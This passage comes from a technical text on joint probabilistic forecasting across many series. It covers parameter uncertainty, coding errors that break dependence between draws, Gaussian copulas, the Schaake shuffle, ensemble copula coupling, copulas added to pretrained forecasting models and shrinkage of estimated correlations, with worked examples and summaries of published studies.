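Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ|D) = E[Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ|θ)|D] + Cov(E[Yᵢ|θ], E[Yⱼ|θ]|D)

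If the series are independent given θ, the expected conditional covariance is zero, but the covariance of the conditional means usually isn't. The coin from Wen and colleagues that always lands the same way is an extreme case. Its chance of heads, p, is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. Given p, the tosses are independent and each has mean p, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Their forecast covariance is therefore the variance of p, which is 2/9. The forecast variance of a single toss is also 2/9, so the correlation is 1. For the forecaster who is certain that p = 2/3, the covariance is zero.

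Parameter uncertainty can add positive covariance, negative covariance or none. If the planner is unsure how a fixed load will be split between two regions, the covariance is negative, because a higher share for one means a lower share for the other. If each region has its own parameters and these are independent in the posterior, uncertainty about them adds no covariance.

### Fifty series with a common uncertain level

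Suppose a company forecasts next week's sales in 50 similar shops. Expected sales are the same in every shop, but the company is unsure of this common level, which has a posterior mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. Each shop's sales also have independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. The variance of one shop's forecast is 25 + 100 = 125. The covariance between any two shops is 25, all from the uncertain common level, so their correlation is only 25/125 = 0.2.

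For the average of n shops, the noise averages out and the error in the level does not:

Joint draws: variance = 25 + 100/n

Independent sampling: variance = 125/n

| Number of shops | Standard deviation of the average, joint draws | Standard deviation under independence | Actual coverage of the 90% interval that assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.20 | 1.58 | 38% |
| 200 | 5.05 | 0.79 | 20% |

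As the number of shops grows, the correct standard deviation approaches 5, while the one calculated by assuming independence approaches zero. A company that samples each shop's forecast independently will therefore be most overconfident about its largest groups of shops.

Independent draws instead overstate how unequal sales will be across shops. The natural measure of this inequality is the variance across the 50 shops within one row. The common level moves every shop by the same amount, so it doesn't affect this variance. In joint draws, the expected value is the variance of one shop minus the covariance of a pair, 125 − 25 = 100. Independent draws give 125, because each shop then has its own error in the level. The 50 point forecasts are all 100, so their variance is 0, but this doesn't mean that all the shops will sell the same amount.

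### Coding mistakes that destroy dependence

Most of these mistakes leave every marginal forecast unchanged, so charts of single series look normal. The table shows their effects in the example with 50 shops.

| Procedure | Standard deviation of one shop | Covariance of a pair | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct joint draws | 11.2 | 25 | 5.20 |
| Fixing the level at its point estimate | 10 | 0 | 1.41 |
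| Redrawing the level for each shop | 11.2 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Shuffling the draws of each shop | 11.2 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Sorting the draws of each shop | 11.2 | 125 | 11.2 |
| Saving quantiles and averaging them | 11.2 | – | 11.2 |

*Fixing the parameters* at a point estimate is the only mistake in the table that also affects the separate forecasts. It makes them slightly too narrow, so a 90% interval for one shop has only 86% coverage. Widening each shop's interval would correct the marginals but leave the covariance at zero.

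A program can redraw the parameters for each series if it loops over the series and picks a random posterior draw inside the loop. The outer loop should run over the draws, with all the series forecast inside it.

*Shuffling* usually happens by accident, when someone fits a separate model to each series and joins the outputs by draw number, although draw 17 of one model has no connection to draw 17 of another. Deleting failed simulations from one series but not from the others also misaligns the rows. The symptom is a correlation near zero between every pair of columns. With 1,000 draws, correlations between independent columns have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a true correlation of 0.2 would be easy to see.

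Sorting each series' draws separately, perhaps to read off quantiles, puts the highest values of all the series in the same row and makes the joint forecast comonotone.

Forecasters often save only each series' quantiles to reduce storage, but the dependence between the series cannot be recovered from them. If a user then averages the 5% quantiles across 50 shops, and does the same with the 95% quantiles, the resulting interval for the shops' average sales extends 18.4 on either side of the mean instead of the correct 8.5.

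*Summarising before combining* means averaging each series over the draws first and computing the statistic afterwards. This gives the correct expected total but not the correct expected maximum. The average sales forecast is 100 for every shop, so the maximum of the averages is also 100. Taking the maximum within each draw and then averaging gives about 122.5, because at least one shop usually sells more than its average.

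A forecaster can check for several of these cases by shuffling each column of stored draws separately and recomputing the final answer. If the spread of a total hardly changes, the draws already had little dependence between series. The forecaster then has to find out whether the series really are unrelated or whether the model or code failed to preserve their dependence.

### Errors in forecast covariances

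Even correct code only estimates the covariance, because the number of draws is finite. With 1,000 independent draws in the shop example, the estimated covariance of one pair has a standard error of about 4, compared with a true value of 25. There are 1,225 pairs of shops, so some estimates will probably be as low as 12 or as high as 38, even though every true value is 25. The estimated standard deviation of the average has an error of only about 2%. Computing the desired statistic directly in each row is therefore better than deriving it from a covariance matrix estimated from the draws.

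A forecaster who needs the covariance itself can estimate it more precisely with the law of total covariance. Instead of simulating sales, the forecaster computes the conditional means and the conditional covariance from the model for each posterior draw, then adds the average of the conditional covariances to the covariance of the conditional means. The standard error of this estimate is about 1.1 in this example, because the shops' own noise no longer enters the calculation.

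More draws do not help if the posterior is poorly approximated. Some fast methods approximate it by treating all the parameters as independent. If the data show that two regions' growth rates are related, such a method loses the part of the covariance that comes from this relation. Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, tested how well Gaussian processes and several types of Bayesian neural network estimate predictive correlations. On synthetic data, they compared each model's correlations with the known true ones. The models differed significantly in accuracy, so a Bayesian model can still get the forecast covariances wrong.

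The model may also omit a source of correlation. In *Regional Probabilistic Fertility Forecasting by Modeling Between-Country Correlations*, Fosdick and Raftery (2012) found that the Bayesian model the United Nations used for fertility rates had approximately correct coverage for single countries but drew each country's shocks independently. They added correlations that depend on whether two countries share a border, belong to the same region or once had the same colonial ruler. This left the forecast for each country unchanged. At low and moderate fertility, the correlation is 0.46 for countries that share a border and a region but not a former colonial ruler, and 0.11 for countries that share none of these.

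They then compared forecasts for 22 world regions over four five-year periods with the actual values:

| Stated coverage | Actual coverage, independent shocks | Actual coverage, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 75% |
| 90% | 78% | 84% |
| 95% | 89% | 94% |

The correlated version's coverage was closer to the stated level in each case, but its intervals were still slightly too narrow. There are only 88 outcomes, and neighbouring regions and periods are probably related, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The test also favours the correlated version somewhat, because Fosdick and Raftery estimated the correlations from data that include the test period.

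The correlations matter more when a region's population is spread over many countries. Once all countries have completed the transition to low fertility, the correlations triple the variance of the forecast for Eastern Africa, which has 15 countries, none with more than 22% of the region's women. They raise the variance by only 10% for Northern America, where 90% of women live in one country.

### A dynamic copula model

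The examples so far mostly use normal distributions, which fit many series badly. Monthly murder counts are small whole numbers, and unemployment is skewed. *A dynamic copula model for probabilistic forecasting of non-Gaussian multivariate time series* (Zito and Kowal, 2025) combines a joint Bayesian forecast with a separate, unrestricted marginal distribution for each series.

Every observed series has a hidden normal counterpart. The hidden series depend on a smaller number of common factors, which follow a vector autoregression. The method estimates the hidden values using only the ranks of each series' past observations. It then matches the hidden values to the observed ones to estimate each marginal distribution without assuming a particular shape. Each posterior draw contains dependence parameters, along with a hidden history and a marginal distribution for every series. To make a joint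 draw, the forecaster simulates the factors forward, generates the hidden values of all the series from them and converts each value to the observed scale using that series' marginal distribution from the same posterior draw. Most earlier Bayesian copula methods fixed the marginal distributions at point estimates, which leaves out the uncertainty about them.

Zito and Kowal tested the copula model on ten monthly crime counts from New South Wales, forecasting one month ahead from 2000 to 2023. They compared it with a Bayesian vector autoregression and two count models. The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how well a forecast distribution predicts a single number; lower scores are better. The copula model had the best CRPS for all ten crimes. For murder it scored 1.53, compared with 11.29 for the best alternative. On 14 quarterly US economic series,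 it had the best CRPS for eight and tied for best on a ninth. Its 95% intervals were the narrowest for all 14, with coverage between 90% and 97%.

The copula model's large margins on the crime data partly reflect weak competitors. The vector autoregression's 95% intervals for monthly murders were 438 cases wide on average, compared with 11 for the copula model. The gap was smaller when the test included only three of the crimes. All of these scores are computed for one series at a time, so they cannot show whether the model gets the dependence between series right.

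### Wind power over 72 hours

In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Temporal Trajectories of Regional Power Production*, Thorarinsdottir, Løland and Lenkoski (2019) forecast Germany's total wind power for each of the next 72 hours and scored the forecasts of two combined quantities, the 72-hour total and the highest hourly value. The dependence is between hours of one series, but the calculation is the same as for 72 separate series.

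Their Bayesian models predict the cube root of wind power from forecast wind speed and are trained on the previous 100 days. The *full model* estimates the regression coefficients together with the correlation of errors between neighbouring hours. A simpler model links the coefficients of neighbouring hours but treats the errors as independent, and the simplest treats both the coefficients and the errors as independent between hours. They also made a version of each model with a copula, which adds dependence estimated from that model's past errors. The table gives the CRPS, in megawatt-hours for the total and megawatts for the maximum.

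| Model | Total, without copula | Total, with copula | Maximum, without copula | Maximum, with copula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 34,868 | 34,758 | 946 | 927 |
| Independent errors | 37,712 | 30,465 | 1,679 | 935 |
| Independent errors and coefficients | 38,161 | 31,066 | 1,871 | 1,096 |

Adding dependence to the model with independent errors lowered the CRPS by 19% for the total and 44% for the maximum. The marginal forecasts were the same in both versions, so the whole improvement came from the dependence. The full model already had correlated errors, and adding the copula hardly changed its scores.

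The errors also match the theory. Forecasts that ignored dependence were too narrow for the total and too high for the maximum. Adding the copula barely changed the typical error of the median forecast for the total (43,010 megawatt-hours without it and 43,390 with it), but reduced the error for the maximum from 2,156 to 1,307 megawatts.

The full model had clearly worse marginal forecasts than the model with independent errors, with a CRPS of 676 compared with 564 for single hours on the first day. It still forecast the 72-hour total better than that model, but lost this advantage once the copula added dependence to the other model's forecasts. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues therefore got their best forecast of the total by estimating good marginal forecasts first and adding the dependence afterwards, rather than by estimating everything in one model.

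## Adding dependence to forecasts made separately

In the German wind power study, the researchers had their own models and a record of past errors. Many users have only marginal forecasts, perhaps bought from a supplier, collected from several teams or generated with a pretrained model. They can still make joint draws by adding a copula estimated from past data that cover all the series together.

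### The Gaussian copula step by step

A *Gaussian copula* joins marginal forecasts of any shape using the dependence structure of a multivariate normal distribution. *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems* (2024) uses one to combine separate forecasts for a power system. The method relies on the *probability integral transform* (PIT), which is the probability that a forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. An outcome at the forecast's median has a PIT of 0.5.

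1. For each series i and past date t, compute the PIT from the forecast for that date: uᵢₜ = Fᵢₜ(yᵢₜ).
2. Convert it to a normal score, zᵢₜ = Φ⁻¹(uᵢₜ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.
3. Compute the correlation matrix R of the normal scores across past dates.
4. To make a joint draw, sample one vector z from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix R.
5. Convert each component to a level between 0 and 1: uᵢ = Φ(zᵢ).
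6. Find the value at that level in the new forecast for series i: yᵢ = Fᵢ⁻¹(uᵢ).
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for each further draw.

Suppose the planner's forecast for region 1 last night was normal with mean 100 megawatts and standard deviation 10, and demand was 110. The PIT is 0.84 and the normal score is 1, which for a normal forecast is the error divided by the forecast's standard deviation. The planner calculates these scores for both regions over several hundred evenings and finds a correlation of 0.6 between the two regions' scores.

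For tonight, region 1 has the same forecast as before, and region 2 has a skewed one, a lognormal distribution with a median of 80 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale. The planner draws two independent standard normal numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, and sets

z₁ = 1.2

z₂ = 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.32

The corresponding levels are 0.885 and 0.626. At these levels the two forecasts are 112.0 and 85.3 megawatts, so the total in this draw is 197.3 megawatts.

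Each zᵢ has a standard normal distribution whatever the correlations in R, so each uᵢ is uniform and each yᵢ follows its own marginal forecast. Changing R therefore changes only the dependence between the series. But the correlations in R are between the hidden normal variables zᵢ, and they generally differ from the correlations between the forecast values. If two lognormal forecasts each have a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, a correlation of 0.5 in R gives a correlation of 0.38 between the forecast values. A planner who needs the forecast covariance should calculate it from the joint draws, not from R.

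The Gaussian copula may also underestimate the probability of joint extremes. At a correlation of 0.5, if one region exceeds its 95th percentile, the other has a 24% chance of exceeding its own. This probability falls to 13% at the 99th percentile and approaches zero as the percentile approaches 100. Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest a Student-t copula for series that tend to reach extremes together, because under that copula this probability does not approach zero.

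### Why forecast errors are better than raw series

The normal scores in step 2 are a kind of forecast error. Correlating the raw series instead is easier but can give a badly wrong result, because the forecasts already account for the season.

Suppose one region uses the most electricity in winter, for heating, and the other in summer, for cooling. The seasonal swings have a standard deviation of 20 megawatts in each region and move in opposite directions. Both forecasts predict these swings perfectly. The remaining errors have a standard deviation of 10 megawatts and a correlation of 0.5.

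The raw series have a covariance of −350, with −400 from the seasons and 50 from the errors. Each series has a variance of 500, so the raw correlation is −350/500 = −0.7. A copula with this correlation gives the total a standard deviation of 7.7 megawatts, but the correct value is 17.3. Even independent sampling gives a wider forecast of the total, with a standard deviation of 14.1 megawatts.

Raw correlations can also be too high. If both regions had the same seasonal pattern and independent errors, the raw correlation would be 0.8, but the correct correlation would be zero. *Probabilistic Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Diffusion Copulas* (2026) avoids both mistakes by passing each outcome through its own conditional forecast distribution before modelling dependence. The marginal models can then account for trends and seasons, so the copula models only the remaining noise.

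The planner therefore needs a record of past forecasts as well as past outcomes. If nobody kept one, the planner can rerun the forecasting model on earlier dates, using only the data available at the time. The errors should come from forecasts with the same lead time as the new one, since the correlation may differ between forecasts made a day ahead and a month ahead.

For dependence between dates, the relevant errors are those that a single forecast makes at different lead times. Suppose demand's deviation from its seasonal norm follows an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9, so each day it keeps 90% of its previous value and receives a new shock. The errors of successive one-day-ahead forecasts are then independent. But if the planner forecasts the next two weeks at once, the errors for days 10 and 11 have a correlation of 0.89 because they contain mostly the same shocks. The raw series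 has a similar correlation from one day to the next, 0.9, so raw data can be a reasonable substitute for errors when estimating dependence over time, even though they can be misleading about dependence between series.

### Reordering forecasts by historical rank

A forecaster can also copy dependence from past data without estimating correlations. The *Schaake shuffle*, which Martyn Clark and colleagues published in 2004 for forecasts of rain and temperature, takes the same number of values from each marginal forecast and reorders them so that their ranks match those of past observations.

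Suppose the forecast for series A is five equally likely values, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the forecast for series B is 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24, also equally likely. On five past dates, A's observations had the ranks 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, where 1 is the lowest, and B's had the ranks 2, 1, 5, 3 and 4. The ranks on the first date were 3 and 2, so the first joint draw combines the third-lowest forecast value for A, 10, with the second-lowest for B, 18.

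| Past date | Rank of A | Rank of B | Value for A | Value for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 22 | 33 |

Each forecast still contains the same five values, and the mean total is unchanged at 30. The totals have a standard deviation of 4.15, compared with 3.16 if A and B were independent. The chance of a total of at least 33 is 2 in 5. Under independence, all 25 combinations would be equally likely, and the chance would be 6 in 25.

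The example uses five dates to illustrate the method, but applying it requires far more. The rank correlation in the example is 0.9, but rank correlations computed from five dates have a standard deviation of 0.5 even when the two series are unrelated.

The choice of past dates also matters because the usual Schaake shuffle ranks raw observations instead of errors. According to *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015), Clark and colleagues used dates from other years within seven days of the forecast's calendar date, which removes most of the seasonal pattern. They used the same dates for every location and weather variable, because ranks taken from different dates would contain no information about dependence. The similarity-based version instead selects past dates with forecasts similar to the current one, so a storm forecast, for example, gets its dependence from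 earlier storms. A forecaster with a record of past forecasts can also address the problem directly by ranking PIT values instead of raw observations.

### Ensemble copula coupling

Weather services can also get dependence from repeated runs of a physical model of the atmosphere, each started from slightly different conditions. Each run is a complete simulated future for all locations. The runs usually have systematic errors, such as temperatures that are too low or too little spread between runs. Statisticians can correct each variable separately, but sampling independently from the corrected distributions loses the relations between the variables.

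Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, restore the dependence between separately corrected forecasts by reordering their values. With 50 runs, they take 50 values from each corrected marginal forecast and arrange them in the rank order of the original runs. If run 17 had the third-highest temperature in Berlin and the fifth-highest in Hamburg, then draw 17 gets the third-highest corrected value for Berlin and the fifth-highest for Hamburg. The method needs almost no extra computing, so it is practical for very large problems where estimating a correlation matrix would be infeasible, such as their example of a full weather forecast with 900 million variables.

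Ensemble copula coupling uses the dependence that the physical model predicts under current conditions, so any errors in that dependence pass into the joint forecast. The Schaake shuffle instead infers the dependence from the past. Ensemble copula coupling can produce only as many draws as there are model runs, while the Schaake shuffle can produce as many as there are suitable past dates.

*Multivariate discrete copulas, with applications in probabilistic weather forecasting* (2015) discusses the only direct comparison up to then of the Schaake shuffle and ensemble copula coupling. The Schaake shuffle did better in many settings but not all. The comparison used an ensemble of only 11 runs, which probably put ensemble copula coupling at a disadvantage.

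Reordering can also be combined with a Gaussian copula. The forecaster takes evenly spaced quantiles from each marginal forecast and arranges them by the ranks of a sample from the copula. Using quantiles avoids the sampling error of random marginal draws, which can be considerable when there are only a few dozen draws. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) uses this combination as one of its benchmarks.

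### Influenza seasons

Epidemic forecasters were using copulas before most of today's pretrained models existed. In *Prediction of infectious disease epidemics via weighted density ensembles*, Ray and Reich (2018) forecast the start, peak week and peak height of the United States influenza season. One of their three component models forecast each remaining week of the season separately, then joined the weeks with a copula. They simulated 100,000 trajectories and recorded the three quantities in each one, which gave them a forecast distribution for each quantity.

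Forecasts of a flu season's onset and peak depend heavily on how the weeks are related. A season starts with the first of three consecutive weeks in which the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness is at or above a threshold. If each of three weeks has a 50% chance of reaching the threshold, the chance that all three do is 12.5% if the weeks are independent but 50% if they are comonotone. Independent sampling also produces jagged trajectories, in which a single random spike can become the peak.

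Ray and Reich tested their forecasts on five influenza seasons to compare ways of combining the three models. They did not run a version without the copula, so their results do not show how much the copula improved the forecasts.

### What pretrained models provide

In their 2025 survey, Perez-Diaz and colleagues classified time series models by the richest kind of forecast that each offered when its developers first published it. Their list contains 53 models:

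| Output | Number of models |
|---|---|
| One value for each date | 28 |
| Parameters of a distribution for each date | 7 |
| Quantiles for each date | 7 |
| Simulated trajectories | 11 |

By this count, about four in five models provide no joint distribution over future dates. The categories are somewhat imprecise. For example, the survey classes TACTiS-2 as a model that gives parameters for each date, although it uses a copula to model several series jointly. The survey deals with forecasts of a single series, so a model that simulates trajectories may still treat different series separately, as Sundial, one of the 11, does.

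Some developers no longer simulate trajectories. Amazon's original Chronos model did, but its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, output quantiles instead. Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that the developers reported more accurate and much faster forecasts after the change. This is an improvement for users who need only marginal forecasts.

Anyone who wants to add a copula to these models first has to turn a few quantiles into a complete distribution. Many models give only the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9. Interpolating between them is simple, but on average a fifth of outcomes should fall outside this range, and these often matter most for totals and maxima. Choi and colleagues fill in the upper tail with

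Q(u) = q₀.₉ + (q₀.₉ − q₀.₈) log₂(0.1/(1 − u))

where q₀.₈ and q₀.₉ are the two highest quantiles. Each time the remaining probability halves, the value rises by the gap between these two quantiles. For one of the planner's regions, with a normal forecast of mean 100 and standard deviation 10, this puts the 95th percentile at 117.2 megawatts and the 99th at 127.4. The true values are 116.4 and 123.3. A planner who wants to know about rare extremes will thus get an answer that depends considerably on the tail formula, whatever the copula.

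### Correlated paths for a single series

A user can also get trajectories from a quantile model by simulating one date at a time, as in the Bayesian sampling algorithm. This *autoregressive sampling* produces dependence between dates, but it requires one model run per simulated value, so 100 trajectories of 30 days take 3,000 runs.

Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, run the model once and join its marginal forecasts with a Gaussian copula. The correlation between steps i and j is

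Rᵢⱼ = ρ^|i − j|

where ρ is the correlation between successive values in the series' own history. If ρ = 0.9, neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.9 and days a week apart have a correlation of 0.48.

They tested this on collections of economic, demographic, tourism and other series, using TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and TiRex, with ten trajectories per series. The copula's trajectories generally had variogram scores (a measure of how well a joint forecast captures the differences between pairs of values) as good as or better than those from autoregressive sampling. On a set of 4,227 daily series, the copula was 3.7 times as fast as autoregressive sampling for Chronos-Bolt, 72 times as fast for TiRex and 100 times as fast for TimesFM.

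The marginal forecasts were often better too, especially at long horizons. A copula cannot improve the marginals it receives, so this gain must come from avoiding autoregressive sampling. Baron and colleagues attribute it to accumulating errors, since a poor value sampled early becomes part of the history for all later steps. In one of their examples, a series had been rising almost linearly, but some autoregressive trajectories suddenly grew exponentially.

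They also trained small neural networks to predict the copula's parameters from recent data. The best network achieved a better variogram score than the historical correlation on three of four test collections. The method covers only one series at a time, so a planner with several regions would still need to add the dependence between them.

### A test with identical marginal forecasts

A copula's contribution is usually hard to measure because competing joint forecasts also have different marginals. Choi and colleagues removed this difference by taking evenly spaced quantiles from the marginal forecast for every series and date. Each method could only change how these values were combined into trajectories.

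The study used 14 forecasting tasks with 3 to 28 series each, including weather, air quality, COVID-19 and economic data, and forecasts from Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2. It tested three Gaussian copulas. The first had correlations only across dates, using Baron and colleagues' formula. The second had correlations only across series, estimated from the ranks of past values. The third set the correlation between any two future values to the product of their correlations across series and across dates. The study also tested a version of the Schaake shuffle that reordered the forecast values to match the ranks in past stretches of data.

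The table shows the average percentage improvement over independent sampling with 100 trajectories. The energy score measures the distance between a joint forecast and the outcome. The global mean and maximum are taken over all series and future dates, after the series are put on a common scale.

| Dependence added | Energy score | Variogram score across series | Variogram score across dates | CRPS of global mean | CRPS of global maximum |
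|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across dates | 2.7% | 0.0% | 21.6% | 10.3% | 24.6% |
| Across series | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Both | 2.5% | 4.7% | 21.6% | 6.6% | 26.1% |
| Schaake shuffle | 1.8% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 5.8% | 21.3% |

Adding dependence across dates improved the forecasts much more than adding it across series. This is plausible because most of these series change slowly, and independent sampling makes them jump from one date to the next.

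Adding dependence across series improved the energy score by only 0.02%, while the variogram score for the same forecasts improved by 4.7%. Someone who used only the energy score might conclude that dependence across series doesn't matter, even though the forecasts of the global mean and maximum also improved.

Combining both kinds of dependence usually helped more than the 6.6% gain for the global mean suggests. On 13 of the 14 tasks, the gains ranged from 7% to 23% and averaged 14.6%. On the other task, daily air quality, the score was 98% worse than under independence, but that task had only three forecasts per model, so the result could easily be due to chance.

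Choi and colleagues also checked whether the copula needed the right correlation for each pair of series. In one control, every pair got the average correlation. In the other, they randomly shuffled the series' labels, which kept the same correlations but assigned them to the wrong pairs. The real correlations gave a better variogram score across series than either control on 12 of the 14 tasks. Compared with independence, the real correlations improved this score by about 8 points on average, equal correlations by less than 2, and shuffled labels by less than 1.

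For the global mean and maximum, however, they found no clear difference between the real correlations and the controls. The formula for the variance of a total explains the result for the mean. If all series have the same variance, the variance of their total depends on the correlations only through their average, which both controls preserve. A planner who needs only the total may therefore need just a rough estimate of the average correlation, but one who needs differences between particular regions has to estimate the correlation for each pair.

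The temporal correlation did not need to be precise either. Using a fixed value of 0.9 for every task improved the variogram score across dates by 20.3%, compared with 21.5% for values estimated from each task's history. The difference was within the margin of error. A fixed value of 0.5 improved the score by 7.3%.

Adding both kinds of dependence improved the variogram score across dates on all 14 tasks, but made the score across series worse on three:

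| Task | Length of history | Change in variogram score across series |
|---|---|---|
| New COVID-19 cases in the UK, weekly | 73 weeks | 9.1% worse |
| US economic data, quarterly | 106 quarters | 3.9% worse |
| Electricity transformer data, daily | 164 days | 0.6% worse |

All three have short histories. On the seven tasks with at most 168 past observations, the score across series was on average 0.6% worse than under independence, while on the seven with longer histories it was 10% better. History length may not be the whole reason, because the tasks also differ in other ways, such as the number of series. But correlations estimated from short histories are unstable, and these were also estimated from the raw series instead of forecast errors. The study does not show how much better a copula based on errors would have done.

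The Gaussian copula with both kinds of dependence beat the Schaake shuffle by 0.7 percentage points on the energy score. On the variogram score across series, each was better on seven tasks. The Schaake shuffle needs many past stretches as long as the forecast, and some tasks had few. In a separate test with only ten randomly sampled trajectories, the shuffle's energy score was 1.5% worse than under independence.

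### A model that generates whole trajectories

PathFM, which Yao and colleagues at Amazon released in October 2026, generates all series and dates together, so it needs no added copula. During training, they mix a real future with random noise in varying proportions, and the model learns the direction from the noise towards the real future. To forecast, it starts from pure noise and follows these directions to a complete trajectory. Each new draw of noise gives another trajectory. This normally takes many steps, but they also trained a faster version that takes only one. On one graphics processor, it generated 32 trajectories in 52 milliseconds, compared with 23 milliseconds for Chronos-2 with independent sampling and 161 for TimesFM-3.

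Yao and colleagues tested the trajectories on 94 tasks, using the energy score, a version of it for changes between dates, the variogram score and the CRPS of three quantities: the total, the maximum and the first date above a threshold. They combined these into one path score, on which 0 means no better than repeating the last season and 1 would be perfect. To include models that give only quantiles, they joined the marginal forecasts in several ways:

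| How the marginal forecasts were joined | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.475 | 0.492 |
| Comonotone | 0.460 | 0.474 |
| Ranks from past stretches of data | 0.507 | 0.526 |
| Vine copula, built up from pairs of dates | 0.521 | 0.536 |
| Gaussian copula, correlation from residuals | 0.516 | 0.530 |
| Gaussian copula, correlation from raw history | 0.527 | 0.545 |

The table shows the better result from two ways of filling in the tails. Assuming perfect dependence was even worse than assuming independence, and the simplest fitted copula, Baron and colleagues' method, gave the best results. Estimating the correlation from raw history worked slightly better than estimating it from residuals. One possible reason is that successive one-step residuals can be nearly independent even when the errors within one long forecast are strongly correlated, as in the planner's two-week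 forecast.

The larger version of PathFM, with 300 million parameters, scored 0.546. Its lead over TimesFM-3 with the best copula is far too small to be statistically significant. TimesFM-3 has better marginal forecasts, so this comparison does not show which source of dependence is better. Yao and colleagues therefore also took PathFM's own trajectories, kept every value and changed only how the values were combined:

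| How PathFM's values were combined | Path score |
|---|---|
| As PathFM generated them | 0.552 |
| Gaussian copula, correlation from raw history | 0.532 |
| Independent | 0.467 |

PathFM's learned dependence was clearly better than the fitted copula. But the copula, with just one parameter per series, achieved about three quarters of PathFM's improvement over independence.

PathFM's advantage is largest when there is little past data for estimating a copula. With 64 past observations, PathFM scored 0.434 and TimesFM-3 with the copula scored 0.403. With up to 8,192 observations, the difference shrank to 0.007 and was no longer statistically significant.

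The path score evaluates each series separately over time, so it does not measure dependence between series. To measure that dependence, Yao and colleagues used a variogram score, where lower is better, on 35 tasks with several series. PathFM scored 0.1407, while TimesFM-3 scored 0.1452 with independent sampling and 0.1415 with a copula across both series and dates. PathFM was significantly better than independent sampling but not significantly better than the copula.

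PathFM's marginal forecasts are also somewhat too narrow. Its 90% intervals contained 86.5% of outcomes, so a forecast of a total computed from its trajectories may be too narrow even if the dependence is right.

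## Estimating correlations from limited data

In Choi and colleagues' tests, adding a copula made the forecasts worse across series on three tasks, all with short histories. The main practical objection to joint forecasting is that forecasters have to estimate the dependence between series, often from fewer observations than there are correlations, and a bad estimate can do more harm than assuming independence.

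### How large the errors are

Fifty series have 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 correlations. With T past forecast errors for each series, an estimated correlation has a standard error of roughly

(1 − ρ²)/√T

where ρ is the true correlation. For ρ = 0.3 and 40 observations this is about 0.14, so an estimate anywhere from 0 to 0.6 would be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 330 observations, or more than 27 years of monthly data. The formula also assumes normal errors that are independent from one date to the next. Year-ahead forecasts made every month have overlapping errors, so 40 of them contain much less information.

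With this many pairs, some estimates will be far off. If all 50 series were unrelated, the largest of the 1,225 estimated correlations would still typically be about 0.5 in absolute value. Because there are fewer observations than series, some weighted combinations of the series have an estimated variance of exactly zero, so the joint forecast would show no uncertainty about them.

The total is much less sensitive to these errors. The estimated variances and covariances add up to exactly the variance of the total's past errors, a single number estimated from 40 observations. The corresponding standard deviation has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2T), or 11%, however many series there are. For the planner's ten regions, the estimated standard deviation is 74 megawatts, with a standard error of 8, while assuming independence gives 32. The same relative precision applies to a difference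 between two regions, or any other combination with weights fixed in advance. Estimation errors matter more when the weights come from the estimated matrix, as in the formula for updating some series after observing others, because such weights tend to produce combinations whose variance happens to be underestimated.

Even very short histories can be useful when there are few series. In *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics*, Watts (2026) forecast the chance that a basketball player would reach chosen thresholds for points, rebounds and assists in the same game. Watts fitted a Gaussian copula to the player's earlier games, sometimes only 20, which required estimating just three correlations. The forecasts were scored on about 22,000 player-games by log loss, which penalises a forecast for giving a low probability to what happened. When all three thresholds were at the player's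 own 75th percentile, the loss was 0.249 with the copula and 0.269 under independence. At the 25th percentile, the two losses were almost equal. The copula's advantage over independence hardly depended on the number of past games.

Ng and Tao (2026), in *Vine Copula VAR*, got the opposite result for economic data. They used 14 series and at least 340 months of history to forecast the chance that US employment and industrial production would both fall in a given month. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if both fell, 0 otherwise), so lower is better.

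| Period | Forecasts | Estimated dependence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2005 to December 2019 | 171 | 0.0446 | 0.0408 |
| 2020 to 2024 | 60 | 0.1146 | 0.1019 |

Sampling error may be part of the reason. Ng and Tao estimated the correlations only from forecast errors after the first 240 months, so they had 100 months of errors for the first forecast and about 330 for the last. The standard error of a correlation was about 0.1 at first and still above 0.05 at the end. The marginal forecasts may also have made contractions too likely, and assuming independence could have partly offset this by lowering the joint probability. The marginal forecasts were also the larger source of uncertainty in the joint probability. When Ng and Tao left out the estimation error in the current marginal forecasts, the standard error for 2005 to 2019 fell to 31% of its full value.

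### Shrinkage, common factors and priors

*Shrinkage* pulls the estimated covariance matrix S towards a simpler matrix. A common choice is the matrix D, which keeps the variances and sets every covariance to zero:

(1 − λ)S + λD

Shrinkage therefore multiplies every correlation by 1 − λ. This assumes that the true correlations are fairly close to zero, or at least that the estimates are noisy enough for the reduction in variance to outweigh the added bias.

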